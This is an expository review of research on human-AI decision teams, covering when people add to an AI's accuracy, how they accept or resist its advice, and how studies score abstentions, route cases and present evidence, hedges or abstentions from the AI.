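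This bias is largest when the two members are evenly matched and almost disappears when one performs much better. It is unlikely to explain the average loss of 0.23 standard deviations that Vaccaro and colleagues found, because with 50 people in each group the bias would be at most about 0.08. Researchers can avoid it by using one set of cases to identify the better member and another to compare that member with the team.

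A team can also achieve complementarity and still perform poorly. If a person is right 30% of the time, an AI 35% and the team 40%, the team beats both but is still usually wrong. Average performance can also improve while decisions get worse for some of the people they affect. For example, a team might diagnose most patients better than the AI would but diagnose one ethnic group worse.

Complementarity is a yes-or-no measure, so it doesn't account for the size or cost of an improvement. Suppose a team makes 10 fewer mistakes than the AI in every 1,000 cases, and a person spends two minutes on each case. The organisation pays for more than 33 hours of work to prevent 10 mistakes, or about 3 hours and 20 minutes per mistake. That may be worthwhile if the mistakes are missed cancers, but not if they are misfiled hotel reviews.

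A very accurate AI leaves the team little room to improve on it. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a team that halves its errors will gain only half a percentage point. An experiment that compared separate sets of decisions would need roughly 4,700 decisions from the AI and as many from the team to have an 80% chance of detecting that gain. Most experiments are much too small, so a finding of "no complementarity" would be weak evidence that such a team does no better than its AI.

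Vaccaro and colleagues suggest measures that give more weight to costly mistakes, because a person who makes more small errors than an AI might still prevent a few disasters. They also consider augmentation a suitable measure when some mistakes are especially costly, or when law or ethics requires a human to make the decision. An organisation that cannot let the AI decide alone gains little from knowing that the AI would have done better.

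Ferrario and colleagues propose treating complementarity as evidence about whether a team's decision process is reliable, rather than as the standard for judging every human-AI team. They draw on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. A patient cannot check her own diagnosis, but she may have good reason to accept it if the clinician and the AI have a good record together.

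On this view, past complementarity is one sign of reliability among several. Others include whether performance holds up after the AI is updated, whether the task measures what it should, and whether the people have the right skills and oversight. Ferrario and colleagues provide a checklist for reporting these signs and recommend aiming for "efficient complementarity", which accounts for both the size of the gain and the time, effort and training it requires.

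Their proposal deals with many of the weaknesses above, but it also makes complementarity less important than they suggest. A team that is right 98% of the time fails the test if its AI alone is right 99% of the time, yet the team is still very reliable. A team that is right 70% of the time may pass the test and still be a poor source of diagnoses. A patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis should therefore care mainly about the team's accuracy. The comparison with the AI matters more to the hospital, which has to decide whether the clinician should review every case.

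## How can a study tell replacement from complementarity?

A hospital may not be able to tell whether its clinicians contribute anything just from how often the clinicians, the AI and the two together are right. It also needs to know which cases each got right, and what the clinicians did when the AI disagreed with them.

### Four kinds of case

When a question has a correct answer, the unaided human and the AI are both right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or neither is. Suppose the human is right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

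| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 48% | 12% |
| Human wrong | 32% | 8% |

The AI can correct the human only in the 32% of cases where it alone is right, and the human can correct the AI only in the 12% where she alone is right. If she chose the right answer whenever either of them had it, the team would be right in 92% of cases.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice* (a separate paper from the reanalysis of feedback discussed above), turn these cells into a formula for the accuracy of a person who receives advice:

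team accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 - pAI)(1 - FAR) + (1 - pH)pAI·HR

Here pH and pAI are the accuracies of the person alone and the AI alone. HR, the hit rate, is how often the person accepts right advice after starting with a wrong answer. FAR, the false alarm rate, is how often she accepts wrong advice after starting with a right answer. The three terms cover the cases where both were right, where she kept a right answer despite wrong advice, and where she gave up a wrong answer for right advice.

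With an HR of 90% and a FAR of 80%, the team scores 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 79.2%, which is far better than the human alone but slightly worse than the AI alone. If she accepts only 30% of the wrong advice, the score rises to 85.2%, which is better than either alone.

| How she treats advice | HR | FAR | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 90% | 80% | 79.2% |
| Accepts good advice, resists most bad advice | 90% | 30% | 85.2% |
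| Copies the AI | 100% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Resists most bad advice and some good advice | 70% | 20% | 80.0% |

The last two people and the AI all have the same score. The copyist contributes nothing, which is complete substitution. The other person corrects the AI on nearly 10% of all cases and changes its correct answer to a wrong one on another 10%. An employer trying to improve their decisions would need to treat them differently, because the second person already catches some of the AI's errors and only needs to reject its correct advice less often.

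To be more accurate than the AI, a person must gain more correct answers in the 12% cell than she loses in the 32% cell. If her HR is 90%, her FAR must be below about 73%.

The formula assumes that the human and the AI make mistakes independently, but a researcher who has counted the four cells can use the real counts instead. If the two members had the same individual accuracies but were both wrong on 16% of cases instead of 8%, the human alone would be right on just 4%, and the better team in the example would score 80.4% instead of 85.2%. The formula also assumes that people never change an answer the AI agrees with, and that a team never finds an answer neither member had.

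Other researchers use the same two rates under different names. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses measures from Schemmer and colleagues, whose "relative AI reliance" is the hit rate and whose "relative self-reliance" is one minus the false alarm rate. It also reports the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's. On yes-or-no questions, the agreement fraction would be 94% for the first person in the table and 88% for the second, so it would barely show that only one of them beats the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, separates those for trust, reliance and appropriate reliance, and finds clear gaps in what studies measure.

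### What people do when they disagree with an AI

Berger and colleagues estimated both rates in ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on tasks such as detecting skin cancer and fake hotel reviews. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They accepted its advice only 34% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 20% of the time when it was wrong and they were right.

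The AI was right and the human wrong in 21% of all cases, and the reverse was true in 13%. At those rates, advice would raise people's accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points but leave it about 3.5 points below the AI's, which is augmentation without complementarity.

Signal detection theory measures a person's ability to tell good advice from bad separately from their general willingness to take advice. The ability is d′ = z(HR) - z(FAR), where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. It is about 0.43 for the average rates in these datasets and 0.44 for the constructed person who accepts nearly everything, so they differ almost entirely in how much advice they take. If the real people had accepted advice as freely as the constructed person does, they would have finished about half a point above the AI. The person who scores 85.2% has a d′ of 1.8.

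In six of the datasets, people answered both without and with advice, so the researchers could see who changed their minds. In the other four, different people worked with and without advice, so the estimates are rougher. If 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI on a case and 30% of the advised group did, the estimated acceptance rate would be 10 out of 40, or 25%. This rate captures only the net change, because people who moved away from the AI cancel out people who moved towards it. Berger and colleagues also set the rate to zero wherever the advised group moved away from the AI, which raises the average, and wherever the unaided group already agreed with it unanimously, which lowers the average.

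### A test with two suggestions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues put together 1,886 questions on general knowledge, long documents, reasoning and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. They compared online workers with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, using the model's most common answer from 20 attempts. After they left out a set of factual questions that were too easy for the model, people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

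On some of these questions, people and the AI had different strengths. In one set of web-search questions, all 12 that only people got right needed a single fact, while the AI was better at chaining facts together. In conversations where an AI tutor had a hidden aim, people noticed attempts to coax information out of someone, while the AI detected suspicious links.

The researchers tried to use the 8.9% by routing questions to people when the AI's confidence was low. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%, partly because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. The study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no gain, so the result is almost no evidence of whether routing helped.

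Another group of workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident.

| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People with two suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

People with suggestions were about 10 percentage points more accurate than people without them and 0.6 points more accurate than the AI. The lead over the AI is only 2 answers out of 366, so it isn't evidence of complementarity. The paper also reports a regression in which teams that combined routing with suggestions had 2.7 times the AI's odds of being right, but their actual accuracy was 39.1%, so it is safer to rely on the raw percentages.

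Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is more informative. Suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that people mainly adopted correct suggestions and seldom corrected the AI. That is probably true, but the two gains differ by about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the data do not firmly establish that suggestions helped more where the AI was right.

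People also weren't simply copying the AI. They missed 54 answers that the AI would have gotten right and got 56 right that it would have missed, so the totals nearly match. Some of those 56 may still have come from the AI, because "AI wrong" means that its most common answer was wrong, and its second suggestion was sometimes correct. On the "AI wrong" questions, people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time, and the suggestion they adopted was right in 22% of those cases.

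People seemed to favour the first suggestion, but the evidence comes from seven questions at most, and the researchers did not vary the order of the suggestions. A study could measure the effect directly by showing the same two answers in random order.

Members of the unaided group could search the web and even consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Some of what the study counts as human knowledge may therefore have come from an AI.

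### Adding cautious answers to the cells

The four cells have no place for "I don't know" or for a list of two diagnoses, so researchers usually force such answers into one of them. In the data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, doctors who watched colonoscopy videos could answer "uncertain", and the analysis counted this as wrong. In a study of deepfake videos and another of skin lesions, the analysis randomly assigned answers at the exact midpoint of the scale to one side. In a study of news headlines, the AI was unsure about 65% of the true ones, and the analysis counted these responses as wrong advice, so a reader who kept her right answer after seeing one could count as having resisted wrong advice.

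Treating caution as error makes AI advice look better than it is. Suppose an uncertain doctor adopts the AI's diagnosis. Because her uncertainty was already scored as wrong, a correct diagnosis raises the hit rate, but an incorrect one doesn't change her score. The false alarm rate covers only people who began with a right answer, so it leaves out everyone who gave up a justified "I don't know" for the AI's mistake. In Study 3 of the film experiments, most of the additional mistakes replaced abstentions.

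Forbidding cautious answers doesn't solve the problem. A clinician who is torn between two illnesses and must name one will be right about half the time by luck. If she guesses right and the AI then persuades her to switch to the wrong illness, the study records that she abandoned a correct judgement, even though her first answer was only a guess.

A better record distinguishes five states, both before and after advice. The table below shows how the score changes with each move between states, using the scores from the earlier three-option example: 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for a pair that contains the truth, 0 for abstaining and -1 for any answer that misses the truth.

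| Without advice ↓ / With advice → | Right answer | Pair with the truth | "I don't know" | Pair without the truth | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | -0.5 | -1 | -2 | -2 |
| Pair with the truth | +0.5 | 0 | -0.5 | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| "I don't know" | +1 | +0.5 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| Pair without the truth | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

In a hypothetical case, someone answers 100 questions, first alone and then with an AI that always names one answer. She ends up with a single answer to each question.

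| Answer without advice | Number | Right with advice | Wrong with advice | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 40 | 36 | 4 | -8 |
| Pair with the truth | 25 | 15 | 10 | -7.5 |
| "I don't know" | 15 | 6 | 9 | -3 |
| Pair without the truth | 5 | 2 | 3 | +4 |
| Wrong answer | 15 | 3 | 12 | +6 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 38 | -8.5 |

A researcher who counted only single correct answers would report that the decision-maker improved from 40% to 62%, but her score under the stated scoring rule fell from 32.5 to 24. More than half of that loss came from cases where she was right to give a pair or abstain, which the four original cells don't capture.

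If a wrong answer or a pair without the truth lost only 0.25 points, the same moves would raise her score from 47.5 to 52.5. Researchers should therefore set the penalties before they see the data and tell participants what they are. Otherwise a participant who hedges and one who guesses may just have different ideas of what the researcher wants.

### Why a first answer is not enough

The simplest way to fill in a table of moves is to ask each person for an answer, show them the advice and ask again. However, the experiments on order showed that people tend to follow advice less closely after giving their own answer, and in ordinary use they often see the advice first.

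The first answer may also be worse than she could do alone, because someone who knows that help is coming has less reason to work hard on an answer that won't count. Knowledge she could have supplied herself will then be counted as the AI's contribution. Her second answer may improve just because she has had another look.

Three groups, assigned at random, can separate these effects:

- One group answers twice without any advice.
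- A second group answers, sees the advice and answers again.
- A third group sees the advice from the start.

The first group shows how well people do when they will get no help, and how much a second look helps. Comparing the final answers of the second and third groups shows the effect of asking for a first answer.

Comparing the first and third groups gives the effect of advice as people usually encounter it, but shows only totals, not how individuals changed their answers. If 40% of the first group abstain on a question and 5% of the third group do, the advice stopped at least 35% of people from abstaining. The figure would be higher if the advice also led some people to abstain who otherwise would have answered. The second group's changes of answer help show how many people moved in each direction, as long as its final answers resemble the third group's.

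### Does the human's answer still contain information?

Even someone much less accurate than an AI may have information that the AI lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. If experts know nothing useful beyond the data an algorithm receives, their answers should be unrelated to the truth among cases with identical data.

They applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients to hospital, although only about 42% needed it, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. A rule that admitted only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But it would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed care, compared with about 1% for the doctors.

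The researchers formed pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the doctors knew nothing beyond those facts, swapping should not add errors on average. Swapping would have added errors in 42 of the 1,000 pairs and removed errors in 2. It would have made no difference in the rest, usually because both patients had received the same decision. In 1,000 rounds of random swapping, the swapped decisions never did as well as the real ones.

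The doctors therefore seem to have used information missing from the score, such as whether a patient took blood thinners, even though the score could outperform them on accuracy. The test shows that such information exists, but not that there is much of it. Only 44 pairs in 1,000 provided any evidence. Admission may also have affected a patient's outcome, for instance by making an urgent procedure more likely, which could produce the same pattern even if the doctors had no extra information. A separate specialist decided on those procedures, which reduces this concern. The method also needs close matches, which are hard to find when an algorithm uses hundreds of facts.

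*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose job is to change students' outcomes. Showing that an adviser used her own knowledge well requires a link between her actions and a student's later results, but that link is not enough, because the actions themselves may have helped the student.

Alur and colleagues point out that researchers can match cases on an AI's prediction instead of the data behind it. The test then shows whether human answers add anything to that prediction. Running it on answers given without advice and again on answers given with advice would check directly for crowding out. If the unaided answers add information about the truth and the aided ones don't, people stopped contributing something they had to offer. The aided answers would add nothing if people copied the AI, or if they overruled it at random.

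### How much is the human's information worth?

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this contribution by imagining a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the AI's predictions. The marginal value of the human's information is how much better she could do if she also saw the human's decisions. Starting with the human's decisions and adding the AI's predictions gives the marginal value of the AI's information.

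Whether a study can tell replacement from complementarity depends on what the researcher records. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 80%, the AI is right in 73% of disagreements. A decision-maker who saw only the two answers would be right most often by always siding with the AI, so the human's answers would not improve accuracy. Yet one person in that example reached 85.2%. She must have known more than her answers revealed, such as how sure she was in each case. A study that records only answers can miss that knowledge.

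As with the two flags for a rare disease, the answer also depends on the threshold for acting. Suppose half the patients are ill and treatment makes sense above a 25% chance of illness. When the AI judges a patient healthy, the chance of illness is 20%. If the human disagrees, it rises to 27%, which is above the threshold, so her answers now have some value.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment in which people tried to spot deepfake videos. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. The judgements of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained about 30%. The advice augmented people's judgement, roughly doubling its value, but more than half of the value in the AI's predictions was missing from their final answers, so they were far from simply copying the AI.

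In a second case, they compared radiologists' written reports with five AI models, using blood tests to judge how accurate each was about the patients' hearts. Each model provided useful information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. Nobody in this comparison worked with an AI, so it shows that complementarity was possible but not that any team would achieve it.

In practice, people may gain much less than the marginal value. Guo and colleagues had 421 people estimate house prices with one of two AIs that were almost equally accurate. The first AI used two facts that participants could not interpret, and by one measure its predictions could improve human judgement more than twice as much as the second's (4.6 points of percentage error compared with 2.0). But people's errors fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

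### Separating skill alone from skill with an AI

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that comparing people with and without AI cannot show whether a gain came from adding two contributions together, from substitution or from real interaction. It proposes dividing the information that a human and an AI have about the truth into four parts: what only the human has, what only the AI has, what both have, and what becomes available only when someone combines the two. As an example of the fourth part, a blood reading may be normal for patients on one drug and dangerous for patients on another. If the AI knows only the reading and the nurse knows only the drug, neither can tell whether the patient is in danger, but together they can.

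The data provide only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition of shared information. A common definition sets it equal to the information held by whichever member has less, which means the weaker member never has any information of her own. In the example with accuracies of 60% and 80%, everything the human adds would count as "synergy", even though her mistakes are independent of the AI's. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that this definition isn't suitable everywhere. For now, the four parts are more useful for stating clearly what a study claims than for measuring it.

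A model by Riedl and Weidmann gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with an AI, and adjusts both for the difficulty of the questions. The adjustment matters when people answer different questions with and without help, because harder questions in the assisted set could hide a gain from the AI, and easier ones could create a false gain. The model also allows for people who are best alone not being best with an AI.

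A person who performs well with an AI may still be substituting its answers for their own judgement. Suppose two people each solve 60% of a set of questions alone. With an AI that solves 80%, one of them solves 80% and the other 70%. Under the model, the first would count as the better collaborator, though she may have copied every answer. To tell, researchers need to compare her score with the AI's on the same scale and check what she did when the AI was wrong.

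### When neither side had the answer

A human and an AI may also produce a right answer that neither had at first. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, looked for this in two trivia tournaments. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16. On the relevant questions, the players agreed on a first answer, saw both AIs' answers with explanations and confidence ratings, and then gave a final answer.

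| | Share of questions right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.6% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.5% |
| Players or at least one AI | 80.5% |
| Final answer | 81.4% |

The teams' final answers were more accurate than always picking the right AI would have been. They were also slightly more accurate than a perfect choice among the three starting answers, which would have scored 80.5%, so some of the correct answers must have been new. Gor and colleagues report that teams were right in 5.5% of cases in which neither side had been. This probably means 5.5% of all questions, because teams also gave up some right answers and still scored above 80.5%.

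This is good evidence of complementarity, with some reservations. The organisers commissioned questions on which people and AIs would have different strengths. The right answer sometimes appeared in an AI's explanation even when its official answer was wrong, so part of the 5.5% may reflect information the AI already had. The players could discuss the question a second time after seeing the advice, but no comparison group had a second discussion without AI. First answers earned no points, so teams may not have tried their hardest before seeing the advice.

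The tournament also shows how much a reliance rate depends on which cases it counts. Gor and colleagues define overreliance as leaving a right answer for a wrong AI answer, and put it at 1.5%. They also report that teams rejected misleading advice 88% of the time, which suggests a rate nearer 12%, so the two figures must cover different sets of cases. Neither includes teams that had no first answer. In about half of all cases, teams had no first answer or weren't confident in it, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Since a wrong answer lost no points, this was sensible. With a large enough penalty for mistakes, the same habit would have lowered teams' scores, and the overreliance rate would still have been low.

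An AI's agreement could also mislead teams. When one AI supported the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 60.7% of the time. An analysis that treated the two AIs as a single adviser would have hidden this.

### A checklist for reading a study

1. Does it report the human alone, the AI alone and the team on the same cases, and did the "human alone" really have no AI help?
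2. How many cases fall in each of the four cells, especially the one where only the human was right?
3. How often did people accept right advice and wrong advice, and which cases does each rate include?
4. Could people abstain or name several answers, and does the analysis keep those answers separate from mistakes?
5. Did the researchers set the costs of mistakes and caution in advance, and did participants know them?
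6. Is there a group that never expected advice, and one that had a second look without it?
7. Do the final answers still help to predict the truth once the AI's answer is known?
8. Was the study large enough to detect a gain of the size that would matter?

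## Which ways of giving advice preserve the human contribution?

A diagnostic tool could show the clinician the passages in a patient's notes that bear on the diagnosis and leave the diagnosis to her. Researchers have tested this kind of advice on fact-checkers, and it avoided the overreliance that a full AI verdict produced. Other approaches make the AI express doubt, or have the person and the AI each answer before seeing the other's answer. Few of these experiments measured whether people hedged, so they provide more evidence about accuracy than about caution.

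### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online raters to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed on a verdict as its confidence. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference answers.

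Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 raters each, judged sentences on which the AI was unsure. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The 45% can be calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
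|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but lost about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. Those who saw only the search results and quotations gained 8 points when the AI was right and had no measurable loss when it was wrong. A quotation can help even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can draw a different one.

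Raters also followed the AI's mistakes when they saw its verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. When they saw the verdict alone, they were less accurate than unaided raters on the cases the AI got wrong, but the difference could have been due to chance. Every assisted group was warned that the AI might be wrong, but this did not prevent overreliance.

Two other formats seem to have had little influence. Raters who saw raw search results without selected quotations did about as well as raters with no help. So did raters who saw the AI argue for both verdicts, perhaps because this gave them twice as much text as any other format and many stopped reading.

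The evidence that verdicts with reasoning mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help them. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, and only quotations produced a statistically significant increase in overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If none of the nine had any effect, at least one result that strong would still appear about one time in five. In two other groups, who could earn a bonus for accuracy, raters with quotations scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The statistical evidence that the full output caused harm was much stronger, and the harm appeared again among raters who could earn the bonus.

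Every assisted group of raters took longer per sentence than the unaided group, and quotations added more time than several other formats. A company that wants faster fact-checking might therefore prefer to show verdicts, even though they lead to overreliance.

The experiment also cannot show whether quotations preserve caution. Raters could say they were unable to assess a sentence confidently, but the instructions discouraged this and the analysis counted it as a mistake.

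### Adding evidence to routing

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the study's 1,918 sentences, and the average unaided rater on 75.1%. Jain and colleagues therefore used routing, which had also worked for the Wikipedia fact-checkers described earlier. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences, about 15%, to people.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all sentences |
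|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on the 280 sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw quotations on the 280 sentences | 91.3% |

Routing with quotations removed nearly 30% of the AI's errors. Each human answer was a majority vote of several raters, so this took more labour than having one person check each doubtful sentence. Quotations may help more here than the AI's probability did in the Wikipedia experiment, because a quotation can contain the fact a rater is looking for.

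The advantage of quotations over unaided work is probably smaller than the table suggests. The raters who saw quotations worked later than the unaided raters, and some had already practised the task in earlier rounds. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so both routing results look slightly better than they would on new sentences.

A later round shows how much practice could matter. Unaided raters were now right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. Accuracy was 90.3% when the doubtful sentences were routed to unaided people and 90.5% when they were routed to people with quotations, so the quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Seeing the AI's full output with its confidence score now lowered individual accuracy overall, from 74.1% to 70.0% on the 280 sentences.

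Practice is the most likely explanation for the improvement, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. The raters still contributed after assistance stopped helping them, since routing sentences to them beat the AI alone by 2.6 points. An organisation that introduced quotations to help new staff might benefit from retesting the quotations a few months later and checking whether experienced staff do better without them.

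These results also depend on the AI. The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, and a stronger one would probably leave fewer sentences where people could improve on its judgement.

### Can an AI's hedges restore human caution?

The AI in the film experiments always sounded sure of its answer, and people nearly stopped saying "I don't know". People might be more willing to admit doubt if the AI did too. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested this with recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person who could see a target pattern but not the available pieces told an AI which piece to place where. The AI could see the pieces but not the target, so a description such as "the pink piece" could fit several of them.

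The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves and asked what they would do next in the instructor's position. They could accept a move, have the AI undo it, ask the AI to explain or verify it, or give a more specific instruction. Asking for verification or giving a more specific instruction is a cautious response, because the person neither accepts the move nor declares it wrong. Each participant saw one of five versions of the game.

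| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Responded cautiously |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 16.8% |
| Message with an exact description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 18.8% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 29.3% |
| Description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 28.7% |
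| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 32.1% |

When people had only the original message, they accepted right and wrong moves equally often. An exact description of the chosen piece led them to accept fewer wrong moves without rejecting more right ones. Like the quotations in the fact-checking study, the description gave them something to compare with what they already knew.

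Well-placed hedges helped further. People accepted hedged wrong moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% among people who saw the same moves described without a hedge. However, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges. No AI in ordinary use could do that, because an AI that could identify its wrong moves could choose different ones.

The researchers also placed hedges using the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty. Acceptance of the wrong moves flagged this way fell from 57% to 41%, which could be due to chance. Acceptance of the flagged moves that were right fell from 87% to 49%. Of the 42 flagged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong. But about 64% of all the moves in the study were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have fallen on wrong moves nearly as often.

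Both sets of hedges raised the share of cautious responses by about the same amount, though Poelitz and colleagues report these shares only descriptively. An AI's hedges therefore seem able to make people more cautious wherever they appear, whether or not the advice is correct. A clinician whose diagnostic tool hedged at random would order more tests without catching many more of the tool's mistakes.

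The AI in the recordings, GPT-4.1, was right on only about 36% of the moves, so its confidence may have been an unusually poor guide to whether it was right. Its confidence was a somewhat better guide on a wider set of moves, where it was right more often. Newer models did not hedge readily either. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification on about 6% of the recorded instructions when they were replayed to it. The participants were also judging someone else's game, and their choices had no consequences.

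### What happens when the AI gives no advice?

When an AI abstains, the person decides that case without its influence. Abstaining may also change how the person treats later advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment on this with 455 people, who each made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice.

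For roughly half the participants, the AI gave no advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. The researchers had told these participants that the AI would advise only when it judged its input beneficial. The other participants always received advice. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the recommended option.

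| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial expertise highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention clearly affected people who considered themselves experts differently from other participants. The self-described experts became more willing to take advice from an AI that sometimes abstained. The others seemed to become slightly less willing, but that fall could be due to chance. The response depended on how people rated their own expertise, and their actual accuracy before seeing the advice did not predict it.

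Abstention appears mainly to have stopped self-rated experts from losing patience with the AI's advice. Among experts whose first choice was poor, acceptance fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later in the group that always received advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% in the group whose AI abstained.

The researchers think that letting the AI abstain raised acceptance by reducing mental burden. Self-rated experts reported an average burden of 2.1 out of 5 when the AI sometimes abstained and 2.6 when it never did. But the researchers estimate that the lighter burden accounted for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance differed.

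Another possible explanation is that experts became irritated and stopped listening. On two of the middle decisions, the AI that always advised told people to choose a particular good option even if they had already chosen another good one, which experts may have found pointless. The researchers found no sign that experts who faced more disagreement from the AI were less receptive later, but the whole experiment included only 115 self-rated experts.

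Whether greater acceptance is desirable depends on the quality of the advice. The AI in this experiment recommended only good options, and self-rated experts made better choices when it sometimes abstained. With an AI that made mistakes, the same willingness to accept advice could do harm. The experiment also could not test whether an AI's "I don't know" encourages people to say it themselves, because participants had to choose an option every time.

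McLaughlin and Spiess proposed a neutral "don't know" for cases where an algorithm is unsure. This is more promising than withholding advice at random, but the AI must be able to tell when it is unsure, and the puzzle study suggests that this may be the hard part.

### Making people decide first

A simpler way to protect human judgement is to make people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied ways to do this, which they called cognitive forcing functions, such as requiring people to make their own decision before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite this work as evidence that forcing people to engage with a problem can reduce overreliance. They suggest that showing quotations without a verdict has a similar effect, because raters must reach their own conclusion.

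Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answers to judge well whether to abandon them. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with the AI rejected about two-thirds of its good advice.

### Letting a second person break ties

Berger and colleagues propose having a second person settle disagreements between a person and an AI. The first person and the AI answer independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, the second person decides the case alone, without seeing either answer, and that decision is final. On yes-or-no questions, this gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but it saves the second person's time whenever the first two answers match.

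If everyone's mistakes are independent and both people are equally accurate, the procedure's accuracy is

pH·pAI + pH(1 - pAI)·pH + (1 - pH)pAI·pH

where pH and pAI are again the accuracies of each person and the AI. The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it.

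In the earlier example, where people are right 60% of the time and the AI 80%, the formula gives 74.4%, which is worse than using the AI alone. If the people were right 75% of the time, it would give 86.3%. The procedure changes the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it, so it helps only if the two people are then more likely to be right than the AI. The odds that an AI with 80% accuracy is right are 4 to 1. Two people who agree match those odds if each has odds of 2 to 1, which means being right two-thirds of the time. Each must therefore be right more often than that for the procedure to beat the AI.

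To test the procedure, the researchers recombined answers that people in earlier experiments had given without advice. They compared the results with those of people who had received advice on the same cases. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (about 4.5 on average), and its advantage came from the disagreements.

| Who was right at first | Share of all cases | Final answer right when the person received advice | Final answer right when a second person decided |
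|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Only the first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

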